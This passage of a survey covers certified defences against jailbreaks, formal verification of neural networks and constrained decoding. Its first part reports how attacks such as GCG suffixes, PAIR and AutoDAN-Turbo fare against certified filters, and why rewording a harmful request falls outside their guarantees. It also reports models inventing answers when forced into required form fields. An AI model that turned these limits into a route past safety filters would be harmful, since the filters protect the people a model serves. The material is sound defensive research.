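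The two researchers also tested PAIR, an attack whose prompts read as ordinary language. Its success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. They call this "semantic resilience", because the attack depends on the prompt's meaning, which survives a few misspellings. A defender can allow for this by choosing a larger k or ε, but this weakens the guarantee.

### What newer certificates count

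Other certificates assume a direct limit on the attacker's edits. Most of this work is on text classifiers that sort reviews or news articles into categories, but a checker for harmful prompts is also a text classifier.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies a classifier against insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with random tokens deleted, and the majority label wins. Random deletion is enough to cover all three kinds of edit, because two texts that differ by a few edits become identical whenever the deletions remove every token that differs. The method deletes a larger share of tokens from longer texts, since they can lose more before the classifier fails.

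They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. Because vocabularies are large, an increase of that size corresponds to roughly five more edits. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, one substitution can produce ten million different texts, and five can produce about 10³³.

The edit-distance certificate in Zargarbashi and colleagues' November 2026 paper has the same kind of radius. They point out that substitutions are the worst case, because replacing a token both lowers the guaranteed vote for the winning label and raises the possible vote for its rival. This makes rewording harder to cover, since it consists largely of substitutions.

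Some methods use meaning in the procedure but not in the certified radius. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that swapping a word for a near-synonym can change a model's answer. It first uses a language model to keep only the most informative tokens. It then makes many copies of the shortened text with synonyms in random places, groups the copies by similarity of meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. The certified radius is still the number of tokens that may change, and it applies to the shortened text. One edit to the original could change which tokens the language model keeps, and so count as several edits after shortening.

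*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method makes copies of the prompt, hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each, leaves the system's instructions visible and takes a majority vote across the copies. The "semantic" distance between two prompts is the number of positions in the user's text where the tokens differ, so replacing "safe" with "lethal" counts as a distance of one, the same as replacing "film" with "movie".

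The paper reports an average certified radius of about 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the user's tokens, but its proof does not support this. If an attacker changes one token, that token appears in 70% of the copies. In the worst case, the model changes its answer in all of those copies, which overturns even a unanimous vote. The proof requires the winning label's lead, as a share of the votes, to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of copies that contain no changed token. For one change, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot be larger than 1. The theorem as printed requires only a lead of 1 − 2ρ, or 0.4.

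The proof's condition allows the method to certify a set of changes only if more than half of the copies contain none of the changed tokens. When each copy keeps just 10% of the tokens, that limits the method to six changes, but the paper reports a median radius of 28. Keeping 10% of the tokens also lowers the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 34.2%, compared with 67.9% when 70% are kept. The defence may still be useful in practice, since the measured success rate of the GCG attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that result does not depend on the theorem.

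The disrupt-and-rectify method from Lin and colleagues has no radius at all. It damages each copy of the prompt, repairs it by steps such as spell-checking or paraphrasing, and lets the copies vote. The theorem is about the vote: if the model refuses a single damaged and repaired copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

then the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the required refusal rate is about 0.887.

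Because this theorem does not count edits, it applies to reworded requests as well as to gibberish. But it does not show that the model refuses often enough, which is the difficult part. In the paper's tests, the best version of the method still let an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeed 38% of the time on Vicuna and on Qwen2.5, another small open model. If the condition had held for every prompt at ε = 0.05, the expected success rate would have been at most 5%, so the condition must have failed for roughly a third of the prompts or more.

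| Method | What the guarantee measures | What it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Tokens the attacker inserts | The checker recognises the original request |
| SmoothLLM | Random character changes that the attack can survive | k changes destroy the attack |
| AdaptDel | Tokens inserted, deleted or replaced | Whether the original label is right |
| CluCERT | Tokens replaced in a shortened text | How edits affect the shortening |
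| Certified Semantic Smoothing | Tokens replaced in the user's text | Whether the original label is right |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | Refusal rate over repeated copies | The model refuses one copy often enough |

### A request in other words

"Where can I buy cheap shoes?" and "Which local shops sell inexpensive footwear?" ask for nearly the same thing but have no words in common. Each has six words, so turning one into the other takes six substitutions. Similarly, a 30-token request can differ from a restatement in all 30 tokens.

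Erase-and-check cannot recover the original request from the restatement, because none of the request's tokens appear in it. AdaptDel would need a radius of 30 to cover the restatement. For Certified Semantic Smoothing, every token that a copy keeps has been changed, so ρ is zero and no vote is large enough for a certificate. Showing the model fewer tokens does not solve this. Even if each copy kept only one token out of 30, the method could certify at most 14 changes, because with 15 changes only half of the copies would avoid them.

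A looser restatement that kept half of the original tokens in place would still differ in 15 positions. Counting by position can also exaggerate small edits. Adding one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, so nearly all the positions may differ.

A larger radius would not help either. Thirty substitutions can turn a 30-token text into any other 30-token text, so a classifier with a certified radius of 30 would have to give every text of that length the same label. Even a radius of one can be too large, as a radius of 0.4 was for handwritten digits. "Take two tablets" and "Take twenty tablets" differ by one word, but the first may be safe when the second is not.

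A filter may still reject a restated request, because its checker evaluates the new wording and may detect the harm. That rejection depends on the checker's ordinary accuracy, and the certificate contributes nothing to it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six defences in *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026) and found that fluent requests did not meet the conditions under which the formal guarantees apply.

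### The case for certified filters

The sound certificates are still valid for the manipulations they specify. Kumar and colleagues argue that such proofs are worth having because, as with images, defences without them tend to fail against stronger attacks.

Some serious attacks have used the manipulations that erase-and-check covers. GCG's 20-token suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5, and a single suffix could work for several requests and models. Robey and colleagues also point out that GCG used about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while their defence typically needs no more than 20 per prompt. An attacker can spread those queries over many uses of a suffix, but a defence that stops the suffix also stops everyone who copies it.

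In tests by Lin and colleagues, erase-and-check reduced GCG's success rate to zero on Vicuna and Llama 2, and from 19.4% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5. The remaining successes are consistent with the theorem, because the checker can miss a harmful request and a suffix can be longer than d. The filter also reduced the success rates of fluent attacks on Vicuna, from 98% to 6% for PAIR and from 80% to 37% for AutoDAN-Turbo. A filter can therefore help against attacks its guarantee doesn't cover, although the models tested were small or several years old.

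The same tests included a perplexity filter, an uncertified method that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It reduced GCG's success rate to zero on all three open models and lowered their accuracy on harmless instructions by at most 0.6 percentage points. It did almost nothing against the fluent attacks on those models. So a method that needs less computation worked at least as well as a certified one against the gibberish that GCG produced. The advantage of erase-and-check is that its proof also covers ordinary-looking added text, as long as the harmful request keeps its original words.

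## Formal verification of networks: proofs about regions of vectors

A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about a network by calculating with its weights. Randomized smoothing and erase-and-check only need a classifier's answers, whereas a verifier examines every layer. The verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, such as one score staying higher than another. The region is a set of vectors, usually described by a range for each number in the vector, so it contains infinitely many inputs.

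If the verifier returns "holds", every vector in the region satisfies the condition. If it returns "violated", it usually includes a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. It returns "unknown" if its method is too imprecise or it runs out of time. Most verifiers give a worst-case guarantee with no stated chance of error, although bugs and rounding can still make their results wrong.

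A proof about a region of vectors is useful only to the extent that the vectors in it mean something. Such proofs are therefore more useful for an aircraft controller, where each vector describes a physical situation, than for a text classifier, where most vectors don't correspond to any text.

### Calculating bounds and splitting cases

Interval bound propagation is among the fastest methods. It starts with a range for every input and computes a range for every unit of the network, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes relu(2a − b), where relu(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3], then the unit's output lies in [0.5, 1.1].

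1. Doubling a gives the range [0.8, 1.2].
2. The smallest possible value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. Both ends are positive, so relu changes nothing and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1].

This range is exact, but the method loses precision when a later layer combines several units, because it does not record that they depend on the same inputs. Suppose a second unit computes relu(2a + b), which lies in [0.9, 1.5], and the next layer subtracts the first unit from the second. The true difference is 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. But the method uses only the two ranges, which give a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and an upper bound of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. It therefore cannot prove that the second unit's value is always larger, although this is true. Interval bound propagation is sound but not complete, and the ranges tend to widen with every layer. Researchers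 can partly reduce this widening by training a network to keep its ranges narrow.

Exact solvers such as Marabou split the problem into cases instead. A relu unit is either active, when it passes its input on, or inactive, when it outputs 0. Once the solver has fixed a state for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region violates the condition. In the example above, the first unit is always active, so the solver doesn't need to split it. If b could be as large as 2, 2a − b could be anything from −1.2 to 1.1, and the solver might have to consider both states.

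A network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced the algorithm that Marabou builds on. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their algorithm splits a unit only after five failed attempts to repair its values. Each split narrows the ranges of other units, and splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

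Some queries still take too long to answer. In the tests of *Marabou 2.0* (2024), several queries ran for an hour without an answer, including one that an older version had solved in 55 minutes. Newer verifiers such as αβ-CROWN combine the two approaches, calculating bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

### Aircraft encounters as regions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right,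 strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. The third is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its exact region is:

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- an intruder heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, so almost opposite
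- a speed of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

The solver proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours altogether.

Every vector in this region describes an encounter between two aircraft, and a pilot could judge whether "clear of conflict" would be wrong there. People could also tell when a specification was too strict. For example, another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

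The proof applies to the numbers that reach the network, which may differ from the true positions of the aircraft. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 50 feet, the proof doesn't cover an encounter at 1,790 feet that the sensor reports as 1,830. Engineers who know the largest possible error can widen the region by that amount and run the verifier again.

A larger omission is that the property does not require the network to choose a turn that prevents a collision. It only rules out one piece of advice. At the speeds in the region, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,900 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest available turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet. Two aircraft at the same altitude are usually considered to have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500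 feet of each other horizontally, so the verified advice comes too late to prevent one.

Preventing a collision depends on the advice given during the whole approach and on how the aircraft responds, so a proof of safety has to include the aircraft's movement over time, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed entire encounters by working backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, looking for earlier positions from which the networks' advice would lead there. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found encounters in which the aircraft followed the networks' advice and still collided.

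### The embedding gap

A text classifier takes sentences as input rather than quantities like distance or speed, so another model first has to turn each sentence into a vector, called its embedding. A verifier usually works on regions of these vectors.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study what such proofs cover. One of their examples comes from laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. People can ask about this in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" They used an embedding model with 22 million parameters to turn questions into vectors, and trained a small network to recognise the questions that call for disclosure. They then used verifiers to try to prove that the small network gives the same label throughout a region around each question's vector.

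Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such a region and the meanings it is supposed to represent. Part of the gap is that most vectors in the region are not the embedding of any sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many vectors but only one sentence that a person could type.

Sentences with different meanings can also fall in the same region. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When they asked Vicuna to rephrase it, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in the same verified region, the small network provably gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

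Nobody can run the embedding model backwards to list the sentences in a region, so nobody can review the region as a pilot could review the aircraft property. A program can easily check whether a particular question falls inside the region, but it is just as easy to run the classifier on that question and get its label. The proof is mainly useful for questions nobody has asked yet, so its value depends on how many of those fall in the verified regions.

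### Small regions, large regions and regions built from paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues measured this with two quantities. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier proves the condition. Generalisability is the share of reworded sentences that fall inside the regions. They generated the rewordings automatically, with changes such as typos, deleted words and different tenses. Besides the robot questions, they used a collection of questions that ask for medical advice. A language model wrote some of the rewordings for that collection.

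The simplest region is a cube, which allows each coordinate of a sentence's vector to change by up to a fixed amount. The researchers also built boxes by embedding a sentence with its paraphrases and other variants, then taking the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. For example, if a sentence and two variants had the two-coordinate vectors (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.7), the box would run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. Before computing these ranges, the researchers rotated the coordinates to make the boxes fit more tightly.

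The table gives their results with ERAN, a verifier that calculates tighter bounds than plain intervals. Variants with small word changes define the boxes for the robot questions, and a language model's paraphrases define the boxes for the medical ones.

| Region | Robot questions: verified | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: verified | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
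|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, up to 0.005 per coordinate | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, up to 0.05 per coordinate | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around a sentence's variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The small cubes have excellent verification figures, but they contain only ten of the 11,209 rewordings of the medical questions. Casadio and colleagues describe such results as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The larger cubes contain many more rewordings, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about those cubes.

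Boxes built from variants do better on both measures than cubes of the larger size. On the robot questions, the boxes and the larger cubes have nearly the same volume, so the boxes' shape must account for some of the improvement. The exact solver Marabou also verified more of the boxes than of the larger cubes, with rates of 11.69% and 1.79% for the robot questions and 61.57% and 37.96% for the medical ones. Training the classifier on difficult vectors from inside the boxes raised the rates for boxes to 45.12% and 82.24%.

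The table overstates how useful the boxes are, because its generalisability figures, including the 47.67%, count sentences in boxes that the verifier could not certify. In a later experiment that counted only verified boxes, the best classifier's boxes contained 21.65% of the robot variants and 70.6% of the medical ones. Even these percentages may be too high. They nearly match the shares of boxes that Marabou verified, 21.89% and 73.47%, probably because most of the variants counted were the ones used to define the boxes. A box always contains the sentences it was drawn around, so the result is weak evidence about whether a verified box would contain a new user's question.

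Casadio and colleagues also looked for sentences with the wrong meaning inside verified boxes. In the worst case, they found such sentences in three of roughly 740 verified boxes for robot questions and in none of the medical boxes. One was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" The rate is low, but the search covered only sentences from the same collections and automatic variants of them, and an attacker could look for worse examples.

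The variants can also change the meaning. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's paraphrases of the robot questions. One judged the original label wrong for 20% of them and the other for 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones. In the medical collection, "Where did my period go??" became "I seem to have misplaced my period." A box drawn around such paraphrases can include sentences with the wrong meaning, and the verifier cannot detect this.

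### Proofs over lists of synonyms

Researchers can avoid empty regions by defining the covered set as a list of actual sentences. *SAFER* (2020) describes a version in which every word has a set of approved synonyms, and an attacker may replace up to a stated number of words with their synonyms. A certificate proves that the classifier's label stays correct for every sentence the attacker can produce this way.

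Checking each version of a sentence separately is rarely possible. If each word in a 20-word sentence has seven synonyms, there are 8²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁸. Two papers avoid this with interval bound propagation. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) computes bounds that contain all the allowed replacements for each word, then carries the bounds through the network, which covers every combination at once. The bounds also contain vectors that correspond to no word. These can make the verifier fail to prove a true property, but they cannot make a certificate false. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same idea to synonyms and single-character changes, and reports that verification time does not grow with the number of combinations.

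A person can read the covered set, or at least the synonym list that generates it, which is a clear advantage over a region of embeddings. But the certificate is useful in practice only if each substitution preserves whatever determines the correct label. A list might offer "tool" as a synonym for "machine", but that substitution turns "Are you a machine?", which calls for disclosure, into "Are you a tool?", which is more likely an insult.

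Whether one word can suitably replace another can depend on the task as well as the context. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows logically from another, but may not matter when sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Only some researchers check for such problems.

Current work often generates the synonym lists automatically. *S-GBT* (2026) counts a word's nearest neighbours within a fixed embedding distance as its synonyms, and treats this as a way of preserving meaning. Word embeddings learned from ordinary text often place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together because they appear in similar sentences, so a list made this way needs checking or specially adjusted embeddings. The embedding gap therefore also exists for single words, though people can inspect the list and remove bad entries.

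Synonym lists, like certificates that count token edits, leave out most paraphrases. For example, they don't cover "Am I speaking with a person?" as a paraphrase of "Are you a robot?"

### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the aircraft networks because their self-attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. Interval bounds on such products are loose. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval multiplication treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1.

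*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how such loose bounds often cause false alarms, in which the verifier reports a possible violation that does not exist. Its method uses relu functions to express a tighter bound on each product, so it can reuse techniques developed for relu networks. The method was more precise than the baseline on most tested tasks but took more computation.

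Network size is the other obstacle. A survey of work on text by Casadio and colleagues lists transformers with about a million parameters among the largest verified without random sampling. They put the limit of αβ-CROWN, the winner of the 2024 verification competition, at tens of millions of parameters for networks in general. BERT, a 2018 language model now considered small, has about 110 million, and large language models have billions. Methods based on randomized smoothing had verified networks with about a billion parameters, but with a small chance of error.

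Researchers in 2026 are still trying to raise these limits. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) borrows two techniques for training very large models across many processors. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies synonym certificates to film reviews using seven network designs, including Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer. It presents its results as measurements of what the certificates show, not as evidence of a successful training method.

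Casadio and colleagues think verifiers may never catch up with the growth of language models. They propose placing a small, verified classifier in front of the large model, which would recognise critical questions and send them to a tightly controlled system with fixed rules. Verifying a classifier of this size is feasible, but the proof does not cover the model that produces its embeddings. A verifier that could handle the classifier and the embedding model together might start from sets of real sentences instead of regions of vectors.

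## Decoding constraints: guarantees about the form of the output

A constrained decoder is a program that limits which tokens a language model may write, so that every finished output follows a stated rule. Companies use constrained decoders to get data that other software can read, and researchers use them to get code that compiles. The guarantee covers a set of texts rather than regions of vectors, and like the banned-word filter's guarantee, it holds for any model and any prompt.

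Most of these rules constrain the form of the output, but stronger ones can also constrain part of what a program or a robot's plan does, if someone can define that part exactly.

### How constrained decoding works

The ban on listed words removes the same tokens at every step. A constrained decoder works out a new set of permitted tokens each time:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
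2. A program called a monitor checks, for each candidate token, whether the text so far plus that token can still be completed to a valid text.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (this is called masking) and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum.
4. The decoder draws a token, adds it to the text and starts again. It may end the text only when the text is valid.

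*ChopChop* defines the check in the second step. Let Φ be the constraint. A text ω is completable if Φ accepts ωω′ for some continuation ω′, which may be empty. A monitor is sound if every text it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable text.

An unsound monitor can let the model reach a dead end, where no continuation is valid. Every finished output is still valid if the decoder checks it against Φ, but the model may never finish. An incomplete monitor rules out some valid texts.

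The proof of the guarantee is short. The empty text can be completed into a valid one if any valid text exists, a sound monitor keeps the text completable after every token, and the decoder can stop only at a valid text. Every finished output is therefore valid, but the proof doesn't show that the model will finish. If the output must be a whole number, for example, the model could write digits forever without breaking the rule.

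### A whole number for a drug dose

Suppose a hospital's software asks a model to fill in a prescription form. The schema, which describes the form's fields, requires a whole number for the dose in milligrams. For simplicity, assume each character is one token. Without a constraint, the model would write 50 with probability 44%, 15 with probability 14%, and 100 or 5000 with probability 1% each. In the other 40% of cases, it would open a quotation mark and write "depends on weight".

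The first character is therefore "5" with probability 45%, "1" with probability 15% and a quotation mark with probability 40%. The monitor rejects the quotation mark because no whole number starts with one. Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.6, gives 75% for "5" and 25% for "1". After "50", the model may end the number or add zeros. Both 50 and 5000 are whole numbers, so the guarantee holds either way, but 5000 could kill the patient.

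Now suppose a pharmacist adds a rule that the dose must be between 20 and 100 milligrams. After "50" the monitor rejects another zero, because no number that starts with 500 is in the range. The software now provably never prescribes 5000 milligrams, which is an improvement.

To write this rule, the pharmacist had to know the drug, the unit and the usual patient. Limits that suit an adult taking one dose a day might be wrong for a child, someone with failing kidneys or an hourly dose. The rule could instead set a maximum per kilogram of body weight, but the proof would then depend on the weight entered in the form, which someone would have to check. Even perfect limits wouldn't show that the patient needs the drug.

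### Grammars and types

A context-free grammar defines valid texts through rules for building larger pieces from smaller ones, such as "a sum is a number, a plus sign and a number". *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that turns a customer's schema into a grammar and enforces it, though each supports only part of the standard schema language.

Sound and complete monitors exist for grammars, but text can follow a grammar and still be useless. In a test of *ChopChop*, a model had to write a program in a small language and produced the English sentence "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable". The language lets a programmer write a function's name followed by its inputs, with no punctuation, so the grammar accepts this sentence as a program.

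Types are a stronger constraint. The type of a value is its kind, such as number or text, and many languages reject programs that use a value of the wrong type. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that only 6% of the compilation errors in their models' TypeScript code were syntax errors, and nearly all the others were type errors.

In one of their examples, a model has written "parseInt(num", where parseInt takes text but num is a number. A grammar lets the model continue with ", 10)", but the resulting code doesn't compile. Their monitor searches for operations that turn a number into text, so it rejects that continuation and accepts ".toString()".

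On two sets of programming tasks, the type constraint removed 75% and 52% of compilation errors, while a perfect syntax constraint would have removed 9% and 5%. The number of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5%. With one model, 26 programs compiled only because of the constraint, and 17 of them also passed the tests. The type rules can't ensure that a program does the right thing. In one case, they forced a model to add a missing return statement to a function that finds a number's largest divisor, but returning any number would have satisfied the rules.

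### Programs that run without certain errors

A program can compile and still crash. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, built a decoder for a video game in which a model writes new scripts during play. The decoder tracks which variables exist at each point and their types. They proved that every finished script eventually terminates and causes no run-time errors. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has these properties, so they limited loops in the scripting language and removed features such as recursive function calls.

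"Correctness" here means that the script runs, so a correct script may still not match its description. The constrained model produced usable scripts more often than the unconstrained models. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the results out of 100, it gave 90 or more to 33 of the constrained model's 80 sets of scripts, and to 38 of the 80 it had written itself without constraints. Claude's grades for its own work are doubtful, so the small difference means little, but the proof clearly didn't make the scripts better than a stronger model's.

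*ChopChop* lets users program their own constraints. In one example, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the monitor rejects a plus sign because it would leave the even number 2 in the sum, but it accepts another "2" because 22 can still become an odd number such as 221.

In a more practical use, the model has to rewrite a program without changing what it computes. Equivalence is a property of meaning, and the decoder can enforce it by using the original program as the specification, along with a list of algebraic rules such as x + y = y + x. With this constraint, three small models produced an equivalent program in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 39 under a grammar alone and 26 with no constraint. Any mistake in the original program carries over, because the guarantee covers only equivalence to the original.

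*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) prevents three faults in C programs: dividing by zero, reading a variable before it has a value, and following a pointer that leads nowhere. Its monitor translates the unfinished program and the safety rules into logical formulas, then passes them to an automatic solver. The monitor rejects a program that computes 16 / num without first checking that num is not zero, because no later text can repair the fault.

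One function in their tests uses a list only after the line "assert(arr)", which halts the program if the list is missing. Without that line, the monitor rejected the use of the list. A program that halts therefore satisfies the rule, even where a sudden halt would be dangerous.

Their proof of soundness and completeness assumes a solver that always finds an answer. The real solver reached its five-second limit on 22% to 25% of checks. Rejecting a token whenever this happens would preserve the guarantee but exclude some valid programs. In the experiments, the decoder instead accepted the token and relied on a later check of the longer text, so any text written since the last successful check is unproved. The method also lacks a full model of computer memory, and Maghera and colleagues warn that such specifications are easy to get wrong.

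### Robot plans

A household robot's plan is a list of actions, and each action has preconditions. To put a plate in a dishwasher, for example, the robot must be holding the plate and the dishwasher must be open. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces the format of each action token by token, and the preconditions and the goal over the sequence of actions.

Their results on 342 simulated tasks show that a correct format does little to ensure that a plan achieves its goal. Without constraints, the small model Llama 3 8B completed 21.3% of the tasks. When the decoder enforced only the format, 97.3% of plans ran without error, but just 1.4% achieved their goal, because the model had produced the shortest well-formed plans, which did nothing useful. When the decoder also enforced preconditions and goals, 97.7% of plans ran without error and 90.4% achieved their goal.

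The benefit depends on how much the researchers can encode. On another benchmark, where the prompts leave out most of the objects' properties, 89% of plans ran but only 34% succeeded. The researchers' rules about what a robot can do with each object also rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans.

On a real robot, the monitor starts from the camera software's description of the room, so the proof covers the room as described, which may differ from the actual room. All 60 plans in the physical tests were valid for the room as described, and the robot carried out 51 of them.

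| Constraint | What a finished output is guaranteed to do | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Follow the grammar | Little extra time |
| Types (Mündler and colleagues) | Contain no type errors | 39% and 52% more time on two sets of tasks |
| Scope and run-time rules (Li and colleagues) | Stop, and run without errors | 7.6 tokens per second instead of 18.9 |
| User's own rules (*ChopChop*) | Satisfy the rule, such as equivalence to a given program | About 50 to 230 milliseconds per token, in all but one setting |
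| C safety rules (Maghera and colleagues) | Avoid three faults, if the last check succeeds | Typically 1 to 2 seconds for a successful check |
| Preconditions and goals (Yidou-Weng and colleagues) | Meet the encoded preconditions and goal | 1.6 gigabytes of memory, reduced from 107 terabytes by separating format from actions |

### Why code and plans allow this and prose does not

A programming language's grammar and type rules define which texts are programs, and its standard describes what each instruction does, so a compiler can check a great deal without judgement. A robot has a fixed list of actions, and engineers can write down the conditions for each one. Nobody has a comparable definition of safe medical advice. If the prescription form had a free-text field for advice, the schema would require only that the field contain text.

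Prose would be difficult to monitor even with a perfect checker for finished texts, because the monitor has to judge unfinished ones. Some faults in code are permanent, so a monitor can reject them as soon as they appear. But almost any opening in prose can still lead to something harmless. "Take forty of these tablets" could continue "and you will destroy your liver, so keep to the limit on the packet". A complete monitor would have to accept the opening words, because it could reject a text only when no continuation would make it safe. Whether a continuation makes the text safe also depends on whether people read to the end.

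### How masking changes the model's answers

Under the pharmacist's range rule, the decoder can turn a low dose into the highest one permitted. Without the rule, the model would write 15 with probability 14%, perhaps because the patient is a child. With the rule, it can still start with "1" because 100 starts with 1, but 100 is then the only valid number it can write.

| Answer | No constraint | Any whole number | 20 to 100, masking | 20 to 100, exact |
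|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 73.3% | 75% | 97.8% |
| 15 | 14% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.7% | 25% | 2.2% |
| 5000 | 1% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| "depends on weight" | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column keeps the model's own proportions among the valid answers. Rejection sampling, which draws whole answers until one is valid, produces exactly this distribution, but as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, nobody can say in advance how many attempts it will need. (A version that uses a second "guide" model can bound the probability of a bad output.)

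A decoder could also get the exact distribution token by token. Let h(ω) be the probability that the model, writing freely from the text ω, ends with a valid text. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that the correct probability of a token v is

P(v) × h(ωv) / h(ω).

For the first digit "1", P(v) is 0.15. Only one in 15 of the answers that start with 1 is in the range, so h(ωv) is 1/15. Since h(ω) is 0.45, P(v)h(ωv)/h(ω) is about 2.2%. Masking ignores the size of h and checks only whether a valid continuation exists, so it gives "1" a probability of 25%.

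Calculating h for a real model is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate h from information that the monitor already has. By a standard measure, their distributions were four to five times closer to the exact distribution than those from masking, and generation took at most 25% longer. Their method changes only the probabilities of permitted tokens, so the guarantee still holds. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model to work well under the constraint.

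Distortion causes practical failures as well as odd probabilities. In the video-game experiments by Li and colleagues, the constrained model failed only when it kept generating text, usually repeating itself, until it reached the 1,500-token limit. *ChopChop* describes models that start on an approach the rules forbid and then fill the program with blank space or comments.

Correcting the distortion brings the output closer to the model's own distribution over valid answers, which is an improvement only if that distribution favors good answers. In this example, masking under the whole-number rule already gives that distribution exactly, and the output can still be 5000.

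### Valid answers that hide a refusal

"Depends on weight" may have been the best answer to the hospital's question. The constraint ruled it out, so a doctor who sees "50" in the form can't tell that, without the constraint, the model often would not have given a number.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how forms affect answers to unanswerable questions. Thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to a social-media post, given the number of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves. When answering in prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When the prompt asked for a form with required fields, it did so in all 40. When the form also offered "insufficient evidence" as a value, it never did.

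These trials requested a form but didn't enforce it, so a model could refuse by ignoring it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so all 40 times, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A constrained decoder would have prevented it from replying outside the form.

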